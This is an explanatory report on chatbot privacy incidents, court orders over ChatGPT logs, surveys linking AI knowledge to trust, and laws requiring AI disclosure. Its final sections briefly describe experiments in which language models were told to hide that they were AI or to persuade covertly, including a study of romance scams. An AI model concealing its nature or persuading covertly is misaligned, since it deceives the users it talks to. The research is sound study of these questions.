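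### Right until the policy changed

A user's correct belief about privacy can become false when a company changes its policy. This could have happened to Claude users in September 2025, when Anthropic switched to training on chats by default. Mireshghallah and Li report that the company gave users of its free and paid personal plans until 28 September to opt out. Someone who had picked Claude for its stricter policy and didn't notice the change would have believed that the old policy still applied.

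On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's chats with Meta AI to select advertisements. PPC Land reports that users could not opt out, though Meta excluded WhatsApp conversations unless users had linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. A woman who asked Meta AI to compare mattresses in November could reasonably expect her question not to affect her Instagram advertisements, but the same question could affect them if she asked it in January.

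Knowing about the change was more useful to Claude users than to Meta AI users, because Claude users could adjust a setting, while Meta AI users could only avoid the assistant or keep certain subjects out of their chats. Neither change made anyone's chats public. It is unclear how many people the changes surprised, because there seems to be no survey of what users of either chatbot had expected.

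### When a court overrode the delete button

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's records to find out how often it reproduced their work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting some of those records because it had promised users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

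In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI keep everything. But on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to keep all the chat records it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts, but not large business customers or those software developers whose contracts meant that OpenAI never stored their data.

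Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider and used a hypothetical user to explain her concern. The user finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete his chats. If many people did this, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence that anyone behaved this way and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the preservation order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright.

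Users expected deletion, but OpenAI's policy had an exception for data that the law required it to keep, and Stein pointed to the user agreement, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. A user who had read the policy knew about the exception but could not have known that a dispute over newspaper articles would suspend deletion for ordinary users around the world. According to Slashdot, Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user who tried to join the case, complained that people had received no warning. Wang rejected his request to join. OpenAI's public explanation, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), is dated 5 June, 23 days after the order.

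OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company continued to store some data from April to September, presumably because chats deleted from mid-April onwards were still awaiting removal when the order arrived. The October agreement that ended the duty excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored chats and that it was not handing them to anyone at that time. Users did not get the deletion they expected, but there is no sign that outsiders read the deleted chats.

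### Twenty million chats that users had kept

The publishers did get access to other people's conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers instead, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, but Wang rejected that, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

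Any one chat was very unlikely to be in the sample, but a frequent user was much more likely to have a chat included. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations. If the sample came from 20 billion of them, each had a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, and a person with 500 of those chats had about a 39% chance that at least one was selected.

OpenAI removed identifying details before handing the chats over, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with them. These safeguards may have worked well, since the publishers complained that OpenAI had removed so much that the chats were "unusable". Even so, the people who typed the chats had no idea that a newspaper's lawyers might read them. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records, as Bloomberg Law reported the next day in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*.

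Users who had deleted their chats early enough were probably unaffected. If a user deleted a chat in 2024 and OpenAI removed it on schedule, the chat no longer existed when the court asked for a sample.

In a July 2026 request for penalties, the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and kept deleting some after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had denied similar accusations in 2025 and did not immediately respond to the new ones, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). If the allegation is true, some users got the deletion they had asked for because OpenAI disobeyed a court, though users have no way to find out whether their own chats were deleted.

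### Private is not the same as privileged

Stein accepted that ChatGPT users have "sincere" privacy interests in their conversations, according to the National Law Review. He weighed those interests against the publishers' need for evidence and decided the safeguards were enough. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped telephone calls because users had voluntarily submitted their words to OpenAI.

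Legal privilege gives much stronger protection than a privacy interest. It generally allows a client to withhold confidential exchanges with her lawyer even if they would help the other side. Someone who describes her divorce to a chatbot as she would to a lawyer can't assume that the same protection applies. Some people in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews made a similar mistake when they thought that the American health privacy law covered what they told ChatGPT. In both cases, the user gets help like a professional's and assumes that the professional's legal duties also apply.

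Most people seem unaware that courts can obtain their chats. In a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults by the search company DuckDuckGo, only 25% knew that the government could subpoena AI chats, or demand them as evidence, according to PPC Land. The survey tested six facts about how chatbot companies store, review and disclose conversations, and 43% of respondents knew none of them, as did about a third of active users. DuckDuckGo offers an anonymous chat service, so it benefits if people worry about other chatbots. It set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the results.

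### Did any of this change trust or use?

OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that reliable deletion was essential to its users' trust, and attached ten exhibits to show that members of the public were worried about the order. Complaints show that some people were unhappy, but not how many left ChatGPT or became more careful about what they typed. OpenAI gave no figures for either in its argument, though it could presumably have measured both.

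Nobody seems to have asked people the same survey question shortly before and after any of these events. Separate surveys are a poor substitute. In April 2026, 18% of Americans in a survey by the company Cloaked trusted AI to keep their data secure. In DuckDuckGo's survey two months later, 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect it. The questions and samples differed, so the lower figure doesn't show that trust fell.

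Pew Research Center surveys show that chatbot use grew between 2024 and February 2026, a period that includes the Meta feed, the Grok links and the order to keep deleted chats. It might have grown faster without these events. Worried users may also have kept using chatbots but told them less, which a count of users would not show.

DuckDuckGo finished its survey about four weeks before the Claude links appeared in Google. Asking a similar sample the same questions in August would have given a rough before-and-after comparison, although other news from those weeks could also have affected the answers.

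## Do people who know less about chatbots trust them less?

People who say they know a lot about AI tend to trust it more than people who say they know little. But in most studies that test knowledge, people with low scores are more eager to use AI than people with high scores, even though they think it is less capable and fear it more. None of this research shows that ignorance causes distrust, because it compares people who also differ in many other ways.

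### Trusting too little and too much at once

Whether someone trusts a chatbot too little depends on how often it is right, which varies by subject. Suppose the woman with the low ferritin result asks 100 questions about blood tests, which the chatbot gets right 95% of the time, and 100 about clinics in her town, which it gets right 60% of the time. She relies on it equally for both, checking 20 randomly chosen answers on each subject and accepting the rest. If a check always exposes a mistake, she accepts, on average, four wrong answers about blood tests and 32 about clinics.

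She trusts the chatbot too much about clinics and too little about blood tests, since 19 of those 20 checks only confirm a right answer. Calibrated trust would mean relying on it more for blood tests and less for clinics, which she could do without extra work by using all 40 checks on the clinics.

| How she relies on the chatbot | Blood-test answers checked | Clinic answers checked | Wrong answers accepted |
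|---|---|---|---|
| Equally for both subjects | 20 | 20 | 4 + 32 = 36 |
| According to its accuracy | 0 | 40 | 5 + 24 = 29 |

Across both subjects, the chatbot is right 77.5% of the time. If the woman told a pollster that she trusted about 78% of what it wrote, her trust would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though it does not match the chatbot's accuracy in either subject. Most surveys ask about trust in this general way. They can show that trust is low, but not whether it is lower than it should be.

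### Americans' confidence in AI companies

In February 2026, 59% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Gottfried and colleagues report that both figures were the same in August 2024. A larger share, 71%, expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure.

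Between the two surveys, the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose by 16 percentage points, while confidence in the companies stayed flat. This rules out a large effect of unfamiliarity on trust, but not a smaller one. Even if hearing a lot about chatbots made a person 20 percentage points more likely to have confidence in the companies, the national figure would have risen by only about three points, and bad news about AI could have cancelled that out.

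Politics seems to have mattered more than familiarity with chatbots. Democrats and Republicans had similar confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it. Democrats were more distrustful even though more of them had heard a lot about chatbots (49%, compared with 39% of Republicans).

Pew also asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. It divided the answers by how much people had heard about AI, though the question wasn't about trust.

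| Heard about AI | Positive effect | Equally positive and negative | Negative effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 32% | 39% | 8% |
| A little | 13% | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| Nothing | 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |

People who had heard nothing about AI were mostly unsure about its effect. There were only 127 of them, so their figures could be off by as much as 10 points. Among people who gave an opinion, 43% of those who had heard a lot expected a negative effect, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. This small difference fits the common claim that people who know less are less trusting, but income could explain it, because richer people had heard more about AI and were also more optimistic.

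Adults under 30, however, had heard much more about AI than those aged 65 and over and were more pessimistic about it, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society compared with 35% of the oldest group. Most Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected it to affect the United States negatively over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive effect.

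### Trust in 47 countries

Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the largest international survey, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because one expects it to work well.

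By this measure, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The 54% whom the researchers' headline calls "wary" therefore include the 19% who were neither. For generative AI tools, which include chatbots, 44% of people were willing to trust them.

People trusted AI's abilities more than its safety. Sixty-five percent thought AI systems gave accurate and useful output, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethical. This gap appeared in every country. A user can, without contradiction, think a chatbot will probably explain her blood test correctly and doubt that the company will protect the result.

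People who are wary of AI may still use it carelessly. In the same survey, two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Raising general trust in AI would not help these employees, because they already relied on it when they should have checked its output.

Trust tended to rise with use, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that AI literacy is "associated with" greater trust, and calls literacy an enabler. But the measure of literacy combined whether people had had some training with their own ratings of how much they knew about AI and how well they could use it. It did not test whether they knew how an AI system works.

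Differences between countries follow the same pattern. In emerging economies such as India and Nigeria, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 64% rated their knowledge of it as moderate or high, compared with 39% and 46% in advanced economies. The business school's other explanation is that people in emerging economies may have more to gain from AI. A chatbot's medical advice is more useful to someone with no affordable doctor nearby than to someone who lives near a good clinic, regardless of how much either knows about language models.

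### Why some people stay away from chatbots

*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah et al., 2025) surveyed 422 people about sharing personal data with chatbots. Users generally had fewer privacy concerns than non-users. This is weak support for the idea that unfamiliarity breeds distrust, because a large majority of non-users, explaining in their own words why they didn't use chatbots, said they had no need or opportunity.

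Pew got a different answer when it gave non-users a list of possible reasons. Lack of interest was also the most common major reason there, at 60%, but 54% said concern about their personal information was a major reason, and 45% said the same of doubts about accuracy. The format of the question probably explains much of the difference. People who have never had any use for a chatbot may not think of privacy when asked why they don't use one, but may readily agree that it worries them when they see it on a list.

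Users' trust was also conditional, as half of those in Zufferey and colleagues' survey said they were willing to stop using chatbots for privacy reasons, such as a data leak. They may not all have meant it, since chatbot use in the United States kept growing through the leaks and court orders of 2025.

Some people in the survey ran a language model on their own computers as well as using online chatbots. Setting this up takes some technical skill, and conversations with such a model never reach a chatbot company. Despite their technical skill, these people tended to share more data with online chatbots than ordinary users did, and they used them more often and for more purposes, perhaps because people who are that interested in chatbots find more reasons to use them.

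### People with lower scores were keener to use AI

The strongest evidence against the common claim comes from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, by the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025). They first asked people what they expected. In the largest of four polls, 64% of 301 respondents thought that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% thought they would want to use it less. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim a new AI product at customers who knew more.

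The researchers then ran seven studies. In six of them, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about what AI is, how it works and how to use it responsibly. The researchers compared the scores with "receptivity", or how inclined someone is to use AI. In the table, a negative correlation means people who scored lower tended to be more receptive. The correlations are calculated from the test statistics Tully and colleagues published.

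| Participants | Measure of knowledge | Measure of receptivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Index of AI jobs, courses and programming | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | 25-question test | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17-question test | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
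| 1,006 American adults | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17-question test | Agreement with the four favourable statements | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17-question test | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Depended on the task |

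These effects are modest to very small among individuals. The 1,006 American adults, who matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, rated their preferences from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the AI). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.1 points lower, so people who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings one point lower on average. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in preferences. In the study of 1,000 online participants, they accounted for 0.5%.

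That weakest result matters most for the question of trust. The study used four statements from the polling company Ipsos, including "I trust companies using artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies". The other measures covered whether people would use AI or prefer it to a human, which isn't the same as trusting it. For example, a student who doesn't care about an essay may let a chatbot write it without trusting the chatbot.

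Among the same 1,000 people, those with lower scores thought AI less capable of tasks such as writing a news article or driving a car (the correlation between score and perceived ability was 0.15). They were also more afraid that it would turn against people or make them obsolete. In a follow-up to another of the studies, low scorers considered AI less ethical. On these points, the results fit the common claim that people who know less about AI think worse of it.

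Gillespie and colleagues define trust as both a willingness to rely on AI and an expectation that it will work well. The low scorers were more willing than other people to rely on AI but had lower expectations of how well it would work, so there is no single answer to whether they trusted it more or less.

### Is it because AI seems magical?

Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are attracted to it because it seems magical. When a chatbot tells a joke, someone who doesn't know how it works may assume that it has a sense of humour, which astonishes her and makes her want to use it. Someone who knows that the program has learned patterns from a great many jokes is less impressed, just as a card trick is less impressive to a person who knows how it is done.

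To test this, the researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with low knowledge scores agreed more and reported more awe. In the study of American adults, this sense of magic statistically accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and receptivity. The analysis can't establish whether the sense of magic or the receptivity came first, because people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical.

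The American Marketing Association, whose journal published the research, warns in *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) that emphasizing AI's magic may lead consumers to overestimate it. That is a reasonable worry about advertising, but the low scorers in these studies rated AI's ability lower than other people did.

The study with the consumer panel was the most direct test of the explanation. The researchers created ten pairs of tasks, each from the same line of work. In each pair, one task seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet, and the other did not, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. Each participant saw only one kind of task. Low scorers again preferred AI more than high scorers did for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but high scorers were more receptive to AI for the other tasks.

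This reversal fits the magical explanation, since nobody is likely to find fact-checking magical. It also limits how far the finding applies to chatbots. People mostly use chatbots to look things up, which is closer to fact-checking than to writing editorials, so people who know more could well be more willing to use them for that.

Careless answers might produce some of the same pattern. A participant who clicks at random gets few of the test questions right, and her ratings average out near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly want a human to write editorials but are happy for AI to check facts, careless participants would seem unusually keen on AI for editorials and unusually wary of it for fact-checking, which is the reversal. Tully and colleagues screened for this in most of the studies by turning away people who failed a simple question at the start, such as 12 minus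 4, and one study dropped those who admitted to answering at random. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, but the result stayed significant without them. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though people who pass a question at the start of a survey can still lose interest later.

### Does the result hold for chatbots?

Only the study of 401 online workers included questions about how people had used AI. The measure was their average use across five kinds of tool, only one of which was a writing assistant such as ChatGPT. The others included image generators, website designers and meditation apps. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the published data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, separating the tools.

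The overall link held up, but it came mainly from the other four tools. His model predicts that a person with a very low score has a 50% chance of never having used any given one of those four tools, compared with 82% for a person with a very high score. For writing assistants, the predicted chance rises only from 27% to 35%, and after adjustment for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for independence, the data were consistent with no link.

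Inouzhe Valdes got a different result for writing assistants after using the same adjustments as Tully and colleagues, which left out age and income but included how ready people were to adopt technology in general. Low scorers then reported using writing assistants significantly more often than high scorers. This is probably because high scorers tend to like new technology, which increases their use of chatbots and hides any tendency of knowledge to reduce it. Comparing people who are equally keen on technology removes that influence.

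A company that wants to know whether its less knowledgeable customers use chatbots more should not adjust for their interest in technology, and without that adjustment this sample showed little or no difference. But a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of knowledge has good reason to adjust for it. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Inouzhe Valdes chose to separate the tools after the data were public and the sample had only 401 people. The study of undergraduates gives the original claim some further support, since it was specifically about a chatbot.

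### How use and trust can rise together without knowledge

The international survey's correlation of 0.48 between trust and use doesn't show that people come to trust AI by getting to know it. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom half trust AI and half do not. Half of each group could pass a test on how chatbots work, so knowledge is unrelated to trust. If 74% of the people who trust AI decide to use a chatbot, compared with 26% of the others, the correlation between trust and use is also 0.48.

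| | Use a chatbot | Do not use one | Could pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people who trust AI | 370 | 130 | 250 |
| 500 people who do not | 130 | 370 | 250 |

The correlation between trust and use in this table is 0.48, the same as in the real survey, even though nobody in the table has learned anything or changed their mind. It arises entirely because people who trust AI choose to use it.

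If a pollster asks these people to rate their own knowledge, their ratings can also correlate with trust. Using a chatbot every week makes a person feel familiar with it, so suppose 70% of users call themselves knowledgeable, compared with 30% of non-users. About 60% of those who trust chatbots would then call themselves knowledgeable, compared with 40% of the rest. The pollster could truthfully report that knowledge "is associated with" trust, even though the two groups would do equally well on a test.

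Some people probably come to trust a chatbot after it has helped them several times, while others lose trust after it invents a source. Gillespie and colleagues found signs of such a loss of trust. Across 17 countries, employees' trust in AI at work fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while their use of it increased. In Brazil, the share willing to trust it dropped from 77% to 56%. The researchers suggest that people had encountered errors and made a "healthy recalibration" of their expectations.

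They did not test that explanation, and there are others. For instance, employers may have pressed reluctant staff to use AI. But the fall in trust shows that the correlation between use and trust can mislead. At any one time, people who use AI more trust it more, yet average trust fell as use spread through these workforces.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from treating self-rated and tested knowledge as the same thing. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), found that people who used generative AI rated their knowledge of language technology far higher than non-users rated theirs. The gap was much smaller when people rated their ability to tell AI writing from human writing. Some of the users' confidence may be justified, since about half of them had received some training, compared with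 a quarter of non-users. But when the Searchlight Institute asked Americans how a chatbot produces its answers, regular users did no better than anyone else.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored high on the knowledge test were more sceptical of advanced AI than self-described experts were. Researchers could therefore conclude that knowledge makes people comfortable with AI if they rely on self-ratings, or the opposite if they rely on tests.

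The international survey did include one simple check of knowledge, a question about whether social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI. People in emerging economies again did better, answering correctly 70% of the time, compared with 61% in advanced economies. This gap was half the size of the gap in self-rated knowledge. The right answer was also yes for all three, so anyone who assumes that AI is everywhere would get full marks.

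Comparisons between countries conflict even more sharply. In the KPMG-funded survey, people in the more trusting countries tended to say they knew more about AI, but Tully and colleagues found that the more receptive countries had less AI expertise. On their figures, a country with ten times another's expertise score would score about 20 points lower out of 100 on receptivity. Adjusting for income, education and life expectancy reduces this gap to about 12 points.

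Both results may be correct, because the expertise index is a poor measure of what ordinary people know about chatbots. It counts things such as AI job titles, programming activity and online courses. The United States scored far above every other country on it, but most American adults did not know how a chatbot produces its answers.

Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge but did not try to change it, and they say that others should test whether AI education affects receptivity. Knowledge predicted receptivity even after they adjusted for other traits, but this does not show what would happen if someone taught the low scorers. People who chose to learn about AI may already have been sceptical of it, and may have learned about it for that reason.

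### When distrust is not a deficit

A "trust deficit" may mean that the public trusts AI companies less than the companies deserve, or only that it trusts them too little to use their products with confidence. Pew's figures are evidence that confidence is low, but not that the companies deserve more. One can compare trust in a chatbot's answers with their accuracy, as in the example of the blood tests and clinics. Nobody has a similar score for how responsibly a company behaves, so there is nothing to compare Pew's 59% with.

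A well-informed person could easily belong to that 59%. She might know that chatbot companies commonly train on users' chats by default, and that a court made OpenAI keep deleted ones. It is also reasonable for her to expect AI to make personal information less secure, since people are typing more and more about themselves into these services. In the international survey, 35% of employees said AI had increased privacy and compliance risks at their workplace, and 19% said it had reduced them. Learning more might make such a person more distrustful, which would hardly be a failure of education.

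Distrust of companies also extends to the people who run them. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and the United States found the public wary of both AI and the executives promoting it. People can't find out whether an executive will keep a promise about data by learning how a language model chooses its next word.

Gillespie and colleagues argue that public trust is central to the continued adoption of AI. That may be true, but wider adoption is only good for users if the systems and companies are trustworthy. A company that persuaded more people to trust it without changing its data practices would gain customers without making them any safer.

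Distrust can still be poorly matched to the risk. Companies differ in how long they keep chats and in how easily users can refuse to have their chats used for training. A person who thinks all chatbot companies are equally bad has no reason to choose between them or change a setting, and may become resigned to losing her privacy ("privacy resignation"). Like the woman who checks blood-test and clinic answers equally often, she is just as cautious when the risk is low as when it is high.

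Some distrust comes from mistaken beliefs, such as that chatbots automatically report questions about abortion to the police. Pew asked people how much confidence they had in AI companies but not why, so the 59% it reported could include many people with such beliefs and many who have read the privacy policies.

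## Does telling people they are talking to an AI help?

A notice that a chatbot is an AI changes very little for most people who use ChatGPT or one of its rivals, because they already know. It can matter much more on a sales call or in text messages, where a machine may pass for a person. California, New York and the European Union all have laws on such notices, but they differ on who needs one and how often.

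### What a notice can correct

Suppose the woman with the low ferritin result opens a chat window on her clinic's website and asks whether she should worry. The reply says her result is nothing unusual. If she thinks a nurse wrote it, she may cancel her appointment, since nurses have medical training and could lose their jobs for careless advice. An AI disclosure, a notice that people are dealing with an AI system and not a human, corrects that mistake. It doesn't tell her how the system produced the reply, how often such replies are wrong, or whether anyone keeps her message.

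According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, telling people they are talking to an AI should help them avoid relying on it too much and judge how much to trust what it tells them. That works only if people already have a fairly accurate idea of what AI does well. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database might trust a reply more after learning that it came from a chatbot rather than a nurse.

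Only 6% of Americans in the Searchlight survey thought a human writes each of an ordinary chatbot's replies. A clinic's chat window is harder to judge, because some organisations have staff typing the replies.

### Who has to disclose, and when

In 2018 California passed its first law on disclosing bots, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) calls the first of its kind in the United States. According to the California Legislature's *2019 California Code* (2019), the law applies only when someone uses a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bot that hid what it was but described its product honestly would not seem to break the law either. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* also points out that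 the law has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

Newer American laws deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore fall outside the law even when someone uses it as a confidant.

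California's second law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has a broader definition, covering any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts work tools only if people use them for nothing else, so the definition could include ChatGPT. But adults are entitled to a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway. A company that advertises its app as an AI companion could argue that no reasonable adult would mistake it for a person.

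In 2025, Utah passed disclosure rules for mental health chatbots, and Maine passed a law on chatbots that businesses use with customers.

The EU's rule is the broadest. Article 50(1) of its AI Act applies to almost any AI system meant to interact directly with people, unless its artificial nature is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that extended several of the Act's deadlines, did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Companies could easily have thought it did. The package came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 was due to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the text, images and sound they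 generate.

| Law | Applies from | Who must disclose | When | Repeat notices | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | 1 July 2019 | People who use bots online to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote | No time stated | None | None of its own |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | Every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
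| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would think it human, and always for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors only | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Not in the article itself | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

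LexBlog gives the start dates for the two companion laws, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the EU's fines. The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In California, a person harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue the company. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In the EU, national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement.

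The Commission's guidelines are stricter than the text of Article 50. On the clinic's website, labelling the chat window "assistant" would not be enough, nor would a sentence in the terms and conditions. "This system uses LLMs" would also fall short, because it names the technology but doesn't make clear to an ordinary reader that no human is replying. The guidelines allow companies to rely on the exception for obvious cases only when there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI, and not if users include children or others who might be less likely to realise this. OpenAI probably still has to tell users that ChatGPT is an AI, even though nearly everyone recognises it as one.

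Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough. They call for periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice and AI companions, but warn that people stop seeing notices that appear too often. The guidelines are still advice on how to read the law. The European Commission approved their content in July 2026 but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

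### Sales calls, games and love letters

The most dramatic result predates ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a human or from a chatbot that made highly structured calls. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When customers weren't told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. Telling them before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

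Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss in sales was smaller among people with experience of AI, who are far more common now than in 2019, so the same notice might reduce a company's sales less today. Telling customers later also reduced the loss, but that helps the seller more than the customer, who may have decided by then. Article 50 doesn't allow this delay, because people must know from the start of the first interaction. California's 2018 law probably wouldn't have helped these customers, since it covers only bots that communicate online.

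A second experiment from 2019 separated what people believed about their partner from what the partner was. For *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by not cooperating when the other does. About half the participants played against a person and half against a bot. In each group, the researchers correctly told about half the participants what their partner was and told the rest the opposite.

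People cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%), because the bot rewarded cooperation and tentatively forgave lapses. But people who believed they were playing a bot cooperated less, whatever their partner really was. The gap was about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage, and it was still there after 50 rounds. Another 190 people were told that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

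The bot may have widened the gap. It lowered its expectations when its partners fell short of them, which made it less likely to work towards cooperation. A player who distrusted it at the start could therefore end up with a partner that was harder to trust.

Neither of these machines could hold an open-ended conversation, but language models can. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a small study of romance scams, had people exchange messages for a week with a human and with a language model instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. They trusted the model more. When told afterward that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. They had evidently noticed clues but had no reason to think about them until someone raised the possibility. A notice would have given them a reason, but scammers are unlikely to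 display one.

### A label nobody needed

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice like the one in Article 50. The study ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the article applied, with 1,500 British adults recruited through Prolific, the paid research website. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 60 policies before and after discussing it with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was doing so.

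Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect on persuasion of more than about 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulated they felt.

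Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they hadn't needed it to know they were talking to an AI. In every group, with or without the label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Among those shown no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

But that can't be the whole explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. So a label might not have weakened the arguments even if people hadn't already known they were talking to an AI. Perhaps people can weigh a fact without caring much who presents it, whereas their choices in the cooperation game depended on what they expected their partner to do next.

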